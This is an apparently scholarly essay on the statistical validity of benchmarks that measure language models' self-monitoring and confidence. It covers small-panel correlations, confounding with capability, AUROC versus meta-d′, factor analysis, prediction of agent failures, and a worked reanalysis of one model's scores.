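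Even when two measures are related, many models score high on one and low on the other. If two normally distributed scores correlate at ρ, the chance that a model is above the median on one and below it on the other is arccos(ρ)/π. Among 20 models, that is six or seven for a correlation of 0.5 and about four for 0.8. Cacioli's examples, such as Gemma 3 27B, which asks for help often but has a withdraw delta of only 10.9 points, are therefore compatible with a strong relation.

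A fairer test would measure sensitivity both times. The builder could offer the choice of a hint in one conversation and require an answer to the same question in another. The prospective score would be the rate at which the model asks for a hint on questions it gets wrong, minus the rate on questions it gets right. The test would need harder questions, so that every model makes enough errors.

Petrova and colleagues make a similar claim for MetaLoop, that accuracy does not predict metacognitive ability across 12 models. The published summary gives no correlation or interval. With 12 models, any correlation between −0.57 and 0.57 is non-significant, and no result can pass an equivalence test with a limit below 0.50. If the true correlation were 0.5, the significance test would fail to detect it about 60% of the time.

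The summary also reports that highly accurate models routinely approve their own errors. This finding is stronger because it doesn't depend on a correlation across models. A few accurate models that miss their own mistakes are enough to show that accuracy doesn't guarantee good monitoring, even if the two tend to go together.

### General capability as the rival explanation

The most likely alternative explanation for a high monitoring score is that the model is more capable. Other kinds of benchmark have this problem. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. When they analysed individual questions, a single underlying trait explained responses to an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark together about as well as it explained responses to two capability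 benchmarks.

For the Probe, Oliveira reports the rank correlation of each task with MMLU. The intervals here use Bonett and Wright's standard error.

| Task | Correlation with MMLU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| T1-CC | −0.35 | −0.85 to 0.49 |
| T2-EV | 0.12 | −0.64 to 0.76 |
| T3-KB | 0.73 | −0.06 to 0.96 |
| T4-CR | 0.71 | −0.10 to 0.95 |
| T5-RCV | 0.02 | −0.69 to 0.72 |

Oliveira concludes that T1-CC is distinct from capability and that T3-KB and T4-CR partly track it. The pattern is plausible, but all five intervals include both zero and 0.45. The four-task mean has a correlation of 0.64 with MMLU, but this is little evidence about any one task, because averaging tasks with such different estimates hides the pattern.

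We should expect T4-CR to track capability because its Brier score depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. A model that always states a confidence of 100 gets 67 points before penalties if it answers eight of the 12 questions correctly, and 92 if it answers 11 correctly. Its monitoring is equally uninformative in both cases, and the 25 extra points come entirely from knowing more facts.

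Capability can also make two tasks agree. T3-KB and T4-CR correlate at 0.58 on their scores and at 0.86 on their ranks, partly because Gemma 3 27B's unusually low T3-KB score has less influence on ranks. To see how much of the agreement MMLU accounts for, one can compute a partial correlation:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tasks, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with the capability measure. For T3-KB and T4-CR, the partial correlation is (0.86 − 0.73 × 0.71) / √(0.47 × 0.50), or about 0.70. The interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.96, so the tasks may share much more than general capability or nothing beyond it.

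Controlling for MMLU in a partial correlation removes only part of the effect of capability, because MMLU measures capability imperfectly, particularly among leading models with similar scores. A benchmark builder could control for several capability benchmarks, but each extra control variable widens the confidence interval as much as losing a model would.

Capability matters in larger panels. In CogBattery, Hou and colleagues found a gap of 0.141 between the human and model AUROCs. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap was only 0.026, with an interval that includes zero.

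### The replaced T3-KB items

The original T3-KB items lacked discriminant validity. Scores on them correlated at 0.97 with scores on ARC-Challenge, so the task ranked the eight models almost exactly as a science test would. Oliveira chose the replacement items to lower that correlation, so the new value of 0.54 is weak evidence that the task now measures something distinct.

The first problem is that a builder who tries several sets of items can select one whose correlation with capability is low by chance. Suppose every set has a true correlation of 0.80 with a capability benchmark. In a panel of eight models, each set has about an 11% chance of showing a correlation below 0.50. If the builder tries six sets and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one falls below 0.50 is about half. That set would probably show a higher correlation in new models.

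Noise is another possible explanation. Random error in a score lowers its correlation with everything, including ARC. If the new items measured exactly the same thing as the old ones but the score's reliability dropped to 31% of its previous value, the correlation would fall from 0.97 to 0.54, since (0.54/0.97)² = 0.31. This is plausible because Oliveira's analysis found that only four of the ten new items clearly separated high-scoring models from low-scoring ones.

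The new items may also have moved the problem from one capability benchmark to another. T3-KB has a correlation of 0.73 with MMLU, which Oliveira did not use as the target.

A revision like this can provide evidence of discriminant validity if the builder tests it on models that weren't used to make it. The builder would finalize the new items, set a limit on their correlations with ARC and at least one other capability benchmark, and then check those correlations on models released afterwards. The builder should also report the new items' reliability, because noise alone can lower a correlation.

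### Why accuracy affects sensitivity scores

AUROC avoids one of the Brier score's problems, because a model doesn't automatically get a higher AUROC by answering more questions correctly. But AUROC still tends to be higher for models that are better at the task, and signal detection theory explains why.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats the model's evidence as a single number, x, which is usually above zero for positive sentences and below zero for negative ones. For each type of sentence, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between the two averages is d′. The model answers "positive" if x is above zero, and an ideal observer is more confident the further x is from zero.

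When d′ is small, the two distributions overlap so much that most answers, right or wrong, come from values near zero. When d′ is large, errors still come mostly from values near zero, but right answers usually come from values far from it, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. The observer uses the evidence equally well in both cases. The table shows the results for an ideal observer.

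| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

These figures assume that all questions are equally difficult, and mixing easy and hard questions can raise the AUROC further. So two models with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.90 could be equally good at monitoring and differ only in how well they do the task.

Meta-d′ corrects for this by estimating the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the same confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66, its ratings are as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. Its meta-d′ is therefore 1, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. A second model with the same AUROC but a d′ of 1 has a ratio of 1.

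Servajean and Servajean compared the two measures in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. Each model completed 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio did not, which suggests that difficulty varied between tasks more than the models' self-monitoring did.

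In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral judging speech and writing. When the researchers compared different models on the same task, however, the two measures mostly agreed. A leaderboard based on one task may therefore need the correction less than a comparison across tasks does, if the models have similar accuracy.

The same study shows that equivalence tests are practical when the observations are trials rather than models. Servajean and Servajean set a range of differences too small to matter (−0.05 to 0.05 for AUROC) and called a difference negligible only if its whole 95% interval was inside that range. With thousands of trials, some differences were statistically significant but negligible.

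Meta-d′ is designed for two-choice tasks, so it is a poor fit for the Probe's open-ended questions. For such open-ended tasks, a builder could give stronger models harder questions to keep accuracy about equal across models, but the models' scores would then come from different items.

### Components from eight models

Researchers use factor analysis and principal component analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many tasks. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of task scores that varies most across models. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while remaining uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, expressed as a multiple of one task's variance, and a task's loading is its weight in the component.

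Oliveira applied the method to the Probe's five tasks and kept two components, which account for 74.5% of the variance. T4-CR has the largest loading on the first and T1-CC on the second. These loadings seem to support his interpretation that the components separate confidence across tasks from confidence within a task, but he warns that each loading has a standard error of about 0.35 and calls the result a heuristic.

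The warning is justified, because five unrelated tasks could easily produce similar components. The squared correlation between two unrelated tasks averages 1/(N − 1), which is 0.143 for eight models. The ten squared correlations among the Probe's published scores average 0.149, so the components summarise correlations that are hardly stronger than chance would produce. Kaiser's rule, a common way to choose the number of components, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. It does little to exclude components that arise by chance, because the largest eigenvalue is always above 1 unless every correlation is exactly zero.

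More models make the components more stable, but researchers still disagree about how many there are. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. A study of 591 models found that scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average and that a general factor correlated with parameter count at about 0.6. The number of factors depends partly on the tests and the rules for keeping factors, which differed between studies.

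### Scale in larger panels

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared across the sets. Parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor reflects scale rather than a capability, and proposes a statistical model that includes parameter count explicitly. In that model, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

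The role of scale in this change is less clear than Kearns suggests. His final model also transforms the scores to allow for a curved relation between ability and accuracy. A version with the same transformation but no parameter count gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation, rather than parameter count, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Scale also leaves much of the correlation between tasks unexplained. After Kearns removed its effect from each task, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

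CogBattery shows a similar pattern with tasks from psychology. Hou and colleagues found that the first component accounted for 39% of the variance across 13 tasks and correlated at 0.797 with the logarithm of parameter count. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the first component's share fell to 27%. A second dimension remained but was unstable. When they resampled model families, its similarity to the original ranged from 0.42 to almost 1.

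If several monitoring tasks load on one factor, the benchmark's builder should check whether that factor also predicts scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. If it does, the tasks' agreement is not evidence of a separate monitoring ability.

### Comparing task groups with random groups

Hou and colleagues also tested whether psychological categories explain anything about models' scores beyond general ability. They divided the 13 tasks into five groups by origin: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. If the groups reflect real abilities in models, a model's score on one task should be easier to predict from other tasks in the same group than from tasks in other groups.

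1. They set aside one model family and used the others to fit the predictions.
2. They predicted each task score in the omitted family from the first principal component of the other 12 tasks.
3. They added the average of the other tasks in the same group, after removing what the first component already explained, and measured how much the prediction error fell.
4. They repeated this for every family and compared the result with all 600,600 ways to divide 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes.

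The predefined groups reduced the error by 3.0% (interval −5.9% to 6.0%), and 14.6% of the random groupings reduced it at least as much. Grouping the tasks by response format reduced the error by 4.6%, but the interval for this reduction also includes zero.

A failure to beat random groupings could mean that the groups are meaningless or that the test is too weak to detect them. Hou and colleagues checked this by simulating 100 sets of scores with a known group structure. They based the strength of that structure on human data from five of the tasks, in which correlations were on average 0.16 higher within groups than between them. The interval for the reduction in error excluded zero in only 26 simulations, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence against the groups. The comparison with random groupings was much more sensitive. In 97 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings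 did as well as the true one.

The 14.6% is therefore some evidence that these models lack group structure as strong as people's. This evidence is less conclusive than the 97 makes it look, because Hou and colleagues added the simulation after seeing the results and the human figure comes from only five tasks. When they compared people and models directly on those tasks, the interval for the difference included zero. They also say the result doesn't show that the groups are equivalent to random ones.

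The test provides even less evidence about metacognition in particular. The metacognition group contains only two tasks, confidence rating and wagering, and wagering has a reliability of 0.515 because most models never varied their bets. The same method could work better on a benchmark with four or five reliable monitoring tasks. The builder would leave out one model family and predict its score on each monitoring task from capability benchmarks alone. They would then add the other monitoring tasks as predictors and check whether the error falls more than it does with randomly chosen tasks.

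## Testing external validity

A monitoring score could agree with other measures, differ from general capability, and still be useless to a company that deploys the model. External validity requires that the score predict outcomes outside the benchmark and that it hold for new items, formats and models. A score could meet one requirement without the other. For example, it might rank models the same way on any set of exam questions but not predict how they perform in real work, or it might predict failures well in this year's models but not in next year's.

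### The Probe's correlations with other benchmarks

Oliveira compared the mean of four Probe tasks with five published benchmarks. He labelled each benchmark "convergent" if it should agree with the Probe, "discriminant" if it should differ, or "format" if it tests whether models follow instructions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Label | Models with estimated scores | Rank correlation | Reported 95% interval |
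|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Convergent | 4 of 8 | 0.929 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Discriminant | 3 of 8 | 0.881 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | Format | 4 of 8 | 0.714 | 0.02 to 0.94 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | Discriminant | None | 0.643 | −0.11 to 0.93 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Discriminant | 2 of 8 | 0.381 | −0.44 to 0.86 |

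Oliveira marks all the figures except the one for MMLU as "not validity", including the correlation with TruthfulQA, which would otherwise look like strong evidence of validity. He could not find published scores for every model, so he filled the gaps with estimates. Each estimate was either the score of a similar-sized model from the same company, give or take 3 points, or the median for the company's models of that tier, give or take 5.

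An invented example shows how this can create agreement. Three companies have two models each, and only the first model in each pair has a published benchmark score. The researcher assigns the second model in each pair the first model's score minus one point.

| Model | Monitoring score | True benchmark score | Score the researcher uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| A2 | 78 | 65 | 89 (estimate) |
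| B1 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| B2 | 68 | 88 | 79 (estimate) |
| C1 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| C2 | 58 | 84 | 69 (estimate) |

The true rank correlation is 0.14, but the researcher gets 1.00. An exact permutation test on the six models gives a p-value of 0.003, but only three of the data points are real, and the smallest possible p-value for three points is 0.33. Sibling models tend to have similar monitoring scores, so copying a benchmark score from one to the other nearly duplicates a real data point.

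Copying can exaggerate a negative relation in the same way. Estimating scores from how good a company's models usually are creates the bias towards agreement, because the Probe's mean may also reflect general capability. Oliveira therefore calls the estimates "pro-convergent by construction". The three benchmarks with the most estimated scores have the three highest correlations, though five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern. The reported intervals are also too narrow because they treat estimated scores as real ones. With only the four models that have real TruthfulQA scores, the Fisher interval for a correlation of 0.929 would run from −0.30 to almost 1.

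Even with real scores, these results would not support the Probe. Its correlation with ARC, which should be low, is almost as high as its correlation with TruthfulQA. With eight models, two extra swaps between neighbours in the ranking are enough to lower a correlation from 0.929 to 0.881. T1-CC, the task closest to measuring sensitivity, correlates more strongly with ARC (0.40) than with TruthfulQA (0.13). TruthfulQA is also a doubtful criterion because models taking it don't report how sure they are.

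Researchers with large panels can drop models with missing scores. *One Capability or Many?* did so and kept 96 of 421 model configurations for its main analysis. Dropping models from a panel of eight would leave too few, so the builder should run the missing benchmarks on the models directly.

### Outcomes in use

A better criterion is what happens when someone relies on the model's confidence. Each possible outcome also depends on something other than monitoring:

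| Outcome | Measure | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by a threshold | Share of wrong answers with confidence below a cut-off, and share of right answers also sent for review | Calibration |
| Errors caught by a fixed review budget | Share of wrong answers among the least confident 20%, say | Number of errors |
| Abstention | Points earned when the model may skip a question | Attitude to risk |
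| Delegation | Team accuracy minus the accuracy of the better partner | Willingness to hand over, and knowledge of the partner |
| Failures in agent tasks | Wrong results that the agent submits without asking for help | Skill at the task |

Model B from the ten-question example has an AUROC of 0.786, but checking only answers rated below 80 would catch none of its three errors because all its ratings are above 80. Checking its four least confident answers would catch two of the errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction between ranking and calibration for automated code review.

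Scores also depend on the payoffs. In one of MIRROR's response formats, a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1, and skipping earns 1. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns an average of 3p − (1 − p) points, which is more than skipping earns only when p is above 50%. A model that skips whenever it is less than 80% sure will score lower on average than it could, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

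These outcomes are external only if they come from work that isn't in the benchmark. Calibration on one dataset is a poor substitute for such outcomes. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compared models on six datasets and found that none was the best calibrated on all of them, so a company needs to test its threshold on its own kind of data.

### Agent failures in MIRROR

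Wang made the most direct attempt to connect self-knowledge with failures in agent tasks. He measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight domains, and called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. For each part, a model could attempt it alone, use a tool or defer. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that a model attempted alone and got wrong.

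| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Model gets no information about its abilities | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| Model also gets an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| A separate program decides which parts to hand over | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no detectable difference, and an instruction helped somewhat. Wang concludes that the main problem is control rather than monitoring. But the rate fell to 0.143 partly because of how it is defined. It counts only weak-domain parts that the model attempts itself, and the program hands over weak-domain parts.

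The share of all parts answered correctly, whoever answers them, is a fairer outcome measure. In Wang's supplementary tests, whoever received the parts got 50.2% of them right. At that accuracy, the program raises the share of correct answers from 37.3% to 47.5% by handing over about half of the parts. Handing over a random half would raise it to about 43.7%, if the recipient were equally accurate on those parts. So roughly 6.5 of the 10.2 points come from having a more accurate helper, and only 3.7 from choosing which parts to hand over.

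Confidence was even less useful for choosing which parts to hand over. Wang also tested a rule that handed over the 48.4% of parts with the lowest confidence. It reduced weak-domain failures by 49.8%, about as much as random selection would. In the version of the tasks without tools, handing over nearly the same share reduced them by 56.0%. The comparison leaves out failures in strong domains, which a confidence rule might also catch.

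Wang preregistered a test of whether the "MIRROR gap" predicts confident failures beyond accuracy, and it did not (partial correlation −0.044, p = 0.557). The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it places a bet and its accuracy when it answers freely. Because the gap ignores the size of the bet, this result is weak evidence about whether a real monitoring score would predict failures. The p-value implies about 180 observations, which are combinations of model and subject rather than separate models. Across the 16 models, the published gaps and failure rates correlate at 0.18, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.62.

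### Delegation games

Delegation tests whether a model can use its confidence to help a team. Suppose a model and its teammate each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the model hands over half of the questions. If it chooses them at random, the team gets 60% right. If it keeps the half where its own accuracy is 80% and hands over the half where its accuracy would be 40%, and the teammate still gets 60% of those right, the team gets (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70%.

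In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), models played such a game on science and general-knowledge questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. A model first saw examples of its teammate's right and wrong answers, then chose whether to answer or delegate each new question. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's correctness in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length.

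Many models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, but the highest partial correlation across 17 models and four question sets was only 0.3. Few models showed this tendency on all four sets, so a result from one set may not hold on another. Using the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of its correctness raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5.

Even this limited ability rarely improved the team's results. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most OpenAI models tended not to delegate, even to a much better teammate. A company could therefore benefit little from a model with a good monitoring score, because delegation also depends on tendencies that the score doesn't measure.

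In a second game, Ackerman told models that an earlier answer was wrong, without showing it, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model must predict what it would have answered. In a control version, Ackerman said only that the answer had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, once the changes in the control version are subtracted. The pattern across models also differed from that in the first game, so it would be risky to predict success in one game from success in the other.

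### When self-reports predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Before each task, the models answered either questions about the behaviour being tested or a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt to get about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task.

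Personality scores predicted almost nothing. Specific questions did better, but the result depended on whether the self-report and the task were in the same conversation:

| Task | Average correlation, same conversation | Average correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

For sycophancy, the self-report seems to have influenced the behaviour because it stayed in the conversation. When the self-report and the behaviour were measured in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation. A benchmark builder should therefore measure confidence and the outcome in separate conversations. Models also varied widely around the averages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a correlation of −0.73 on the honesty task even within one conversation.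 These are within-model correlations, so they don't show whether models with higher self-report scores behave better than other models.

More recent models still misjudge their own work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, scored with hidden test cases, and asked each model to forecast its score from the record of its run. All 14 were too optimistic, by 21 points on average, and their 80% intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time.

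The forecasts were still useful for ranking. When Cole and colleagues used them to pick one of a model's eight attempts, they got 41% of the improvement they would have got by choosing the best attempt in hindsight. Sensitivity and calibration scores should therefore predict different outcomes, and a benchmark builder needs to decide which one each task is meant to predict.

### One predictive test

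Monitoring could correlate with an outcome only because capable models do better on both. *One Capability or Many?* offers a way to test this. It predicted scores on withheld benchmarks of professional work, first from a single general index and then from three factors. The index explained 77% of the variance and the factors explained 81%. The factors predicted reliably better than the index with linear methods but worse with tree-based ones, so benchmark builders should also choose the prediction method in advance.

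For a monitoring benchmark, the test could work like this:

1. **Outcome.** Each model completes several hundred new tasks from the intended use and flags any result it doubts. The outcome is the share of wrong results it flags minus the share of right ones, so flagging everything earns nothing.
2. **Baseline.** A regression predicts this outcome from the average of several capability benchmarks.
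3. **Added score.** A second regression also includes the monitoring score.
4. **Held-out models.** The builder leaves out one family at a time, fits both regressions to the others, and predicts the outcomes of the omitted models.
5. **Pre-set gain.** The claim succeeds if the monitoring score reduces the average squared error by at least 10% and the 95% interval for the reduction, from resampling families, is above zero.

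The ten per cent threshold is a choice, and a company might need more to justify the cost of running the benchmark. A builder with enough models should add release date to the baseline, because newer models may be better at both monitoring and doing the work. In *One Capability or Many?*, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability factor.

In a small panel, adding even a useless predictor makes predictions worse, because the regression has to estimate another coefficient from the same few models. If the builder leaves out one model at a time and the scores are normally distributed, the expected reduction in error is:

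gain = 1 − (1 − r²) × (N − 4) / (N − 5)

Here r is the true partial correlation between monitoring and the outcome after controlling for capability.

| N | Extra error from a useless score | Partial correlation needed to break even | Partial correlation needed for a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 3% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Leaving out whole families makes these requirements stricter. The interval requirement is even harder to meet, because detecting a partial correlation of 0.35 with 80% power takes about 65 models, by the earlier rule of dividing 8 by the squared correlation. With 20 models, this test can confirm only a large contribution from monitoring, and eight models are too few to use it.

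### Human comparison panels

It is much easier to recruit hundreds of people than to find hundreds of independent models. Petrova and colleagues tested 460 people on MetaLoop, which gives an interval of only ±0.09 around a correlation of zero. A sample that large can show fairly precisely how tasks relate to one another in people.

Oliveira's 69 volunteers came mainly from LinkedIn, academic Slack groups and direct invitations to people who work in AI. Of the volunteers, 88% used AI daily and 67% had a STEM background. On T1-CC, the correlation between their confidence and correctness was only 0.21 across 125 answers. Across the five tasks, average difficulty for people and average difficulty for models had a rank correlation of 0.70, but the interval ran from −0.48 to 0.98.

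The failed prediction about education (τ = −0.071) counts against Oliveira's idea of developmental stages more than against the tasks as measures of monitoring. Education mainly adds knowledge, and a good monitoring task should separate knowledge from the ability to judge one's own answers. Oliveira plans to repeat the test with at least 100 people, a quarter of them with only a high-school education. A better criterion for people would be whether they seek help on the questions they are about to get wrong.

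Showing that a test is valid for people doesn't show that it is valid for language models, because the same response can have different causes. Petrova and colleagues found that people were loss-averse while models were overconfident. If a bet wins or loses the same number of points, someone who cares only about the expected score should bet when the chance of being right is above 50%, but someone who minds losses twice as much as they value gains should bet only above 67%. A low betting score could therefore reflect loss aversion in a person and poor monitoring in a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also argues against simply applying human tests to language models.

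The link between stated intentions and behaviour only partly transfers from people to models. In people, the correlation is about 0.47. In the self-report study, Kocielnik and colleagues found the same average correlation for sycophancy in models within one conversation, but no correlation across separate conversations.

Human panels are still useful for finding ambiguous questions and putting models' scores in context, as long as the tasks are hard enough. In Wang's pilot, 20 people had a confident failure rate of zero on the agent tasks. But they also answered nearly all the questions in the first experiment correctly, so the result may show only that the questions were easy for them.

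### Rechecking new generations of models

The Probe's results describe models available in April 2026. None of its eight models is among the 14 that Cole and colleagues tested in November. Even consecutive versions can differ a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% on Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%.

Better models make fewer errors on old questions, so their monitoring scores become less certain. New post-training can change how readily a model gives high ratings or asks for help. The Probe's questions and answer keys are public, so later models may have seen them in training.

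Older results don't show whether scores will rise or fall. In the Monitoring Battery, Cacioli found that metacognitive calibration fell with size among Qwen models, rose among versions of GPT-5.4, and stayed flat among Gemma models. A rule that works for most models can also fail for the next one. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) held out each of ten models in turn and tested predictions, made partway through a run, of whether the agent would succeed. Predictions of success were right every time for Gemini 3 Pro but only 78% of the time for GPT-5 mini.

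A minimal recheck doesn't need to repeat the whole validation:

- **Keep the scoring fixed.** Oliveira's plan to draw new T4-CR penalty thresholds for each round makes scores from different panels hard to compare, so the recheck should also report scores without penalties.
- **Rerun two or three old models.** If their scores have changed, the cause may be the software or the service rather than the new generation.
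- **Test at least five new models from different families.** Repeat the checks for parsing errors, unvarying responses and too few mistakes.
- **Add unpublished questions and a second response format.** A model that does well only on the old questions may have seen them, and a model that does well only in the old format may have learned a habit specific to it.
- **Predict the outcome before measuring it.** Use the regression from the original panel, without refitting it, to give each new model a 95% prediction interval.

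If the regression still holds and the five models are independent, two or more will fall outside their intervals only about 2% of the time, so two or more misses should trigger a full revalidation. Fewer misses are reassuring only if the intervals are narrow enough to be useful, since five models can reveal a large change but not a small one. The builder should repeat the check whenever a new generation replaces the models in use, and sooner if a developer changes how a deployed model reports confidence.

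## Using item-level evidence from inside each model

For a claim about one model, the sample is the questions that model answers. A benchmark builder with few models can therefore treat each model as a case study and check whether the findings replicate in the others.

### A panel as a set of replications

Servajean and Servajean ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In a two-choice task, the prompt described one of the answers as risky to give. All three models shifted their decision criterion appropriately, requiring more evidence before choosing the risky answer. With so many trials per model, the result is firm for these three models, but it is weak evidence about models in general. If models were equally likely to shift either way, all three would shift in the same direction by chance one time in four.

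This is a sign test. If N independent models all show an effect in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᴺ. In The Probe, for example, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness on T1-CC is positive in all eight models, ranging from 0.12 to 0.55. Only five of the correlations are significant on their own, and two remain so after Oliveira corrects for testing eight models, but the agreement among all eight gives p = 0.008.

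| Models that agree | p-value if independent | Lowest plausible share of all models with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.06 | 48% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.008 | 63% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.000002 | 83% |

The last column gives the lower end of an exact 95% interval. Even when eight of eight models agree, more than a third of all models might not show the effect.

The Probe's eight models come from only five developers, and models from the same developer are related. Counting each developer once raises the p-value to 0.06. All eight models also answered the same 24 questions, so a quirk of those questions could produce a positive correlation in every model. Testing the models on a second set of questions would be a better check than adding a ninth model.

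### Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores of 88 and 41

The Probe's main result, the gap between Flash's scores of 88 on T1-CC and 41 on T4-CR, is a case study. To illustrate the danger, Oliveira notes that a rule sending answers to a human reviewer when confidence is below 80 would have caught none of Flash's errors on T4-CR.

| Question | Flash's answer | Marked | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in Physics, 1998 | Robert B. Laughlin, Horst L. Störmer, Daniel C. Tsui | Wrong (matching failure) | 100 |
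| Year of the Battle of Lepanto | 1571 | Right | 100 |
| Atomic number of tungsten | 74 | Right | 100 |
| ISO 639-3 code for Scots | sco | Right | 100 |
| Letters in the Hawaiian alphabet | 12 | Wrong | 100 |
| Gauss's birth year | 1777 | Right | 100 |
| Year the Library of Alexandria burned | 48 BC | Right | 95 |
| Longest-serving Irish prime minister | Éamon de Valera | Right | 100 |
| First NATO Secretary-General | Lord Ismay | Wrong (matching failure) | 100 |
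| Strings on a standard viola | 4 | Right | 100 |
| Atomic number of molybdenum | 42 | Right | 100 |
| Ottoman recognition of Greek independence | 1829 | Wrong | 100 |

The four answers marked wrong each add 1 to the total squared error, and the right answer at 95 adds 0.0025. The mean squared error is 0.334, so the score before penalties is 66.6. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a range of 5. With thresholds of 10 and 50, from the middle of Oliveira's candidate values, the penalties are 20 × (1 − 1.4/10) = 17.2 and 10 × (1 − 5/50) = 9.0. Subtracting them gives 40.4, close to the published 41.

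Oliveira concludes that the gap is robust because it stayed between 30 and 56 points across the nine pairs of thresholds he tried. His published formula doesn't reproduce that range. The penalties can't exceed 30 points, so Flash can't score below 36.6, yet two of its nine scores are lower, at 32 and 36. With any of the candidate thresholds, the formula gives Flash a score of about 40 or 41.

The thresholds hardly matter because Flash's ratings are so constant that it loses nearly the full 30 points anyway. The maximum deductions of 20 and 10 points matter much more, and the sweep leaves them fixed. Halving both would raise Flash's score to about 54. Marking matters as well:

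| Marking of Flash's answers | Gap with penalties | Gap without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 47 | 21 |
| Two matching failures corrected | 30 | 5 |
| Hawaiian alphabet also accepted | 22 | −4 |

The two scores are also on different scales. With eight of 12 answers right, uninformative ratings of "100" earn 67 points on T4-CR before penalties, whereas uninformative ratings earn about 50 on T1-CC. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't measure a difference in monitoring.

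Applying T1-CC's rule to the T4-CR ratings puts both tasks on one scale. The correlation between Flash's confidence and its correctness on T4-CR is −0.21, which converts to a score of 39 and would make the gap 49 points. That seems to support Oliveira, but the whole correlation comes from a single rating of 95, given to a correct answer, because every other rating was 100. If Flash had given the 95 to one of its wrong answers instead, the correlation would be 0.43 and the score 71. If it had rated every answer 100, the correlation would be undefined.

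### What survives of the claim

Flash gave a confidence of 95 or 100 on every T4-CR question, including those it got wrong. Marking errors and scoring rules don't affect these ratings. Flash isn't unique in this, though, since three other models never varied their ratings.

The escalation example is accurate for these questions but is weak evidence about others. A rule that catches up to 60% of Flash's errors on similar questions could still miss all four errors here. If only two of the four were real errors, that upper limit rises to 84%.

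Oliveira says his finding would be undermined if Flash's confidence varied on a different set of factual questions. The Profile Atlas shows such variation. In it, Cacioli reports an AUROC for Flash of 0.728 across 1,360 questions and 0.765 on factual recall, which would be impossible if Flash's ratings never varied. Flash also passes Cacioli's validity screen there when ratings of 90 or more count as high confidence.

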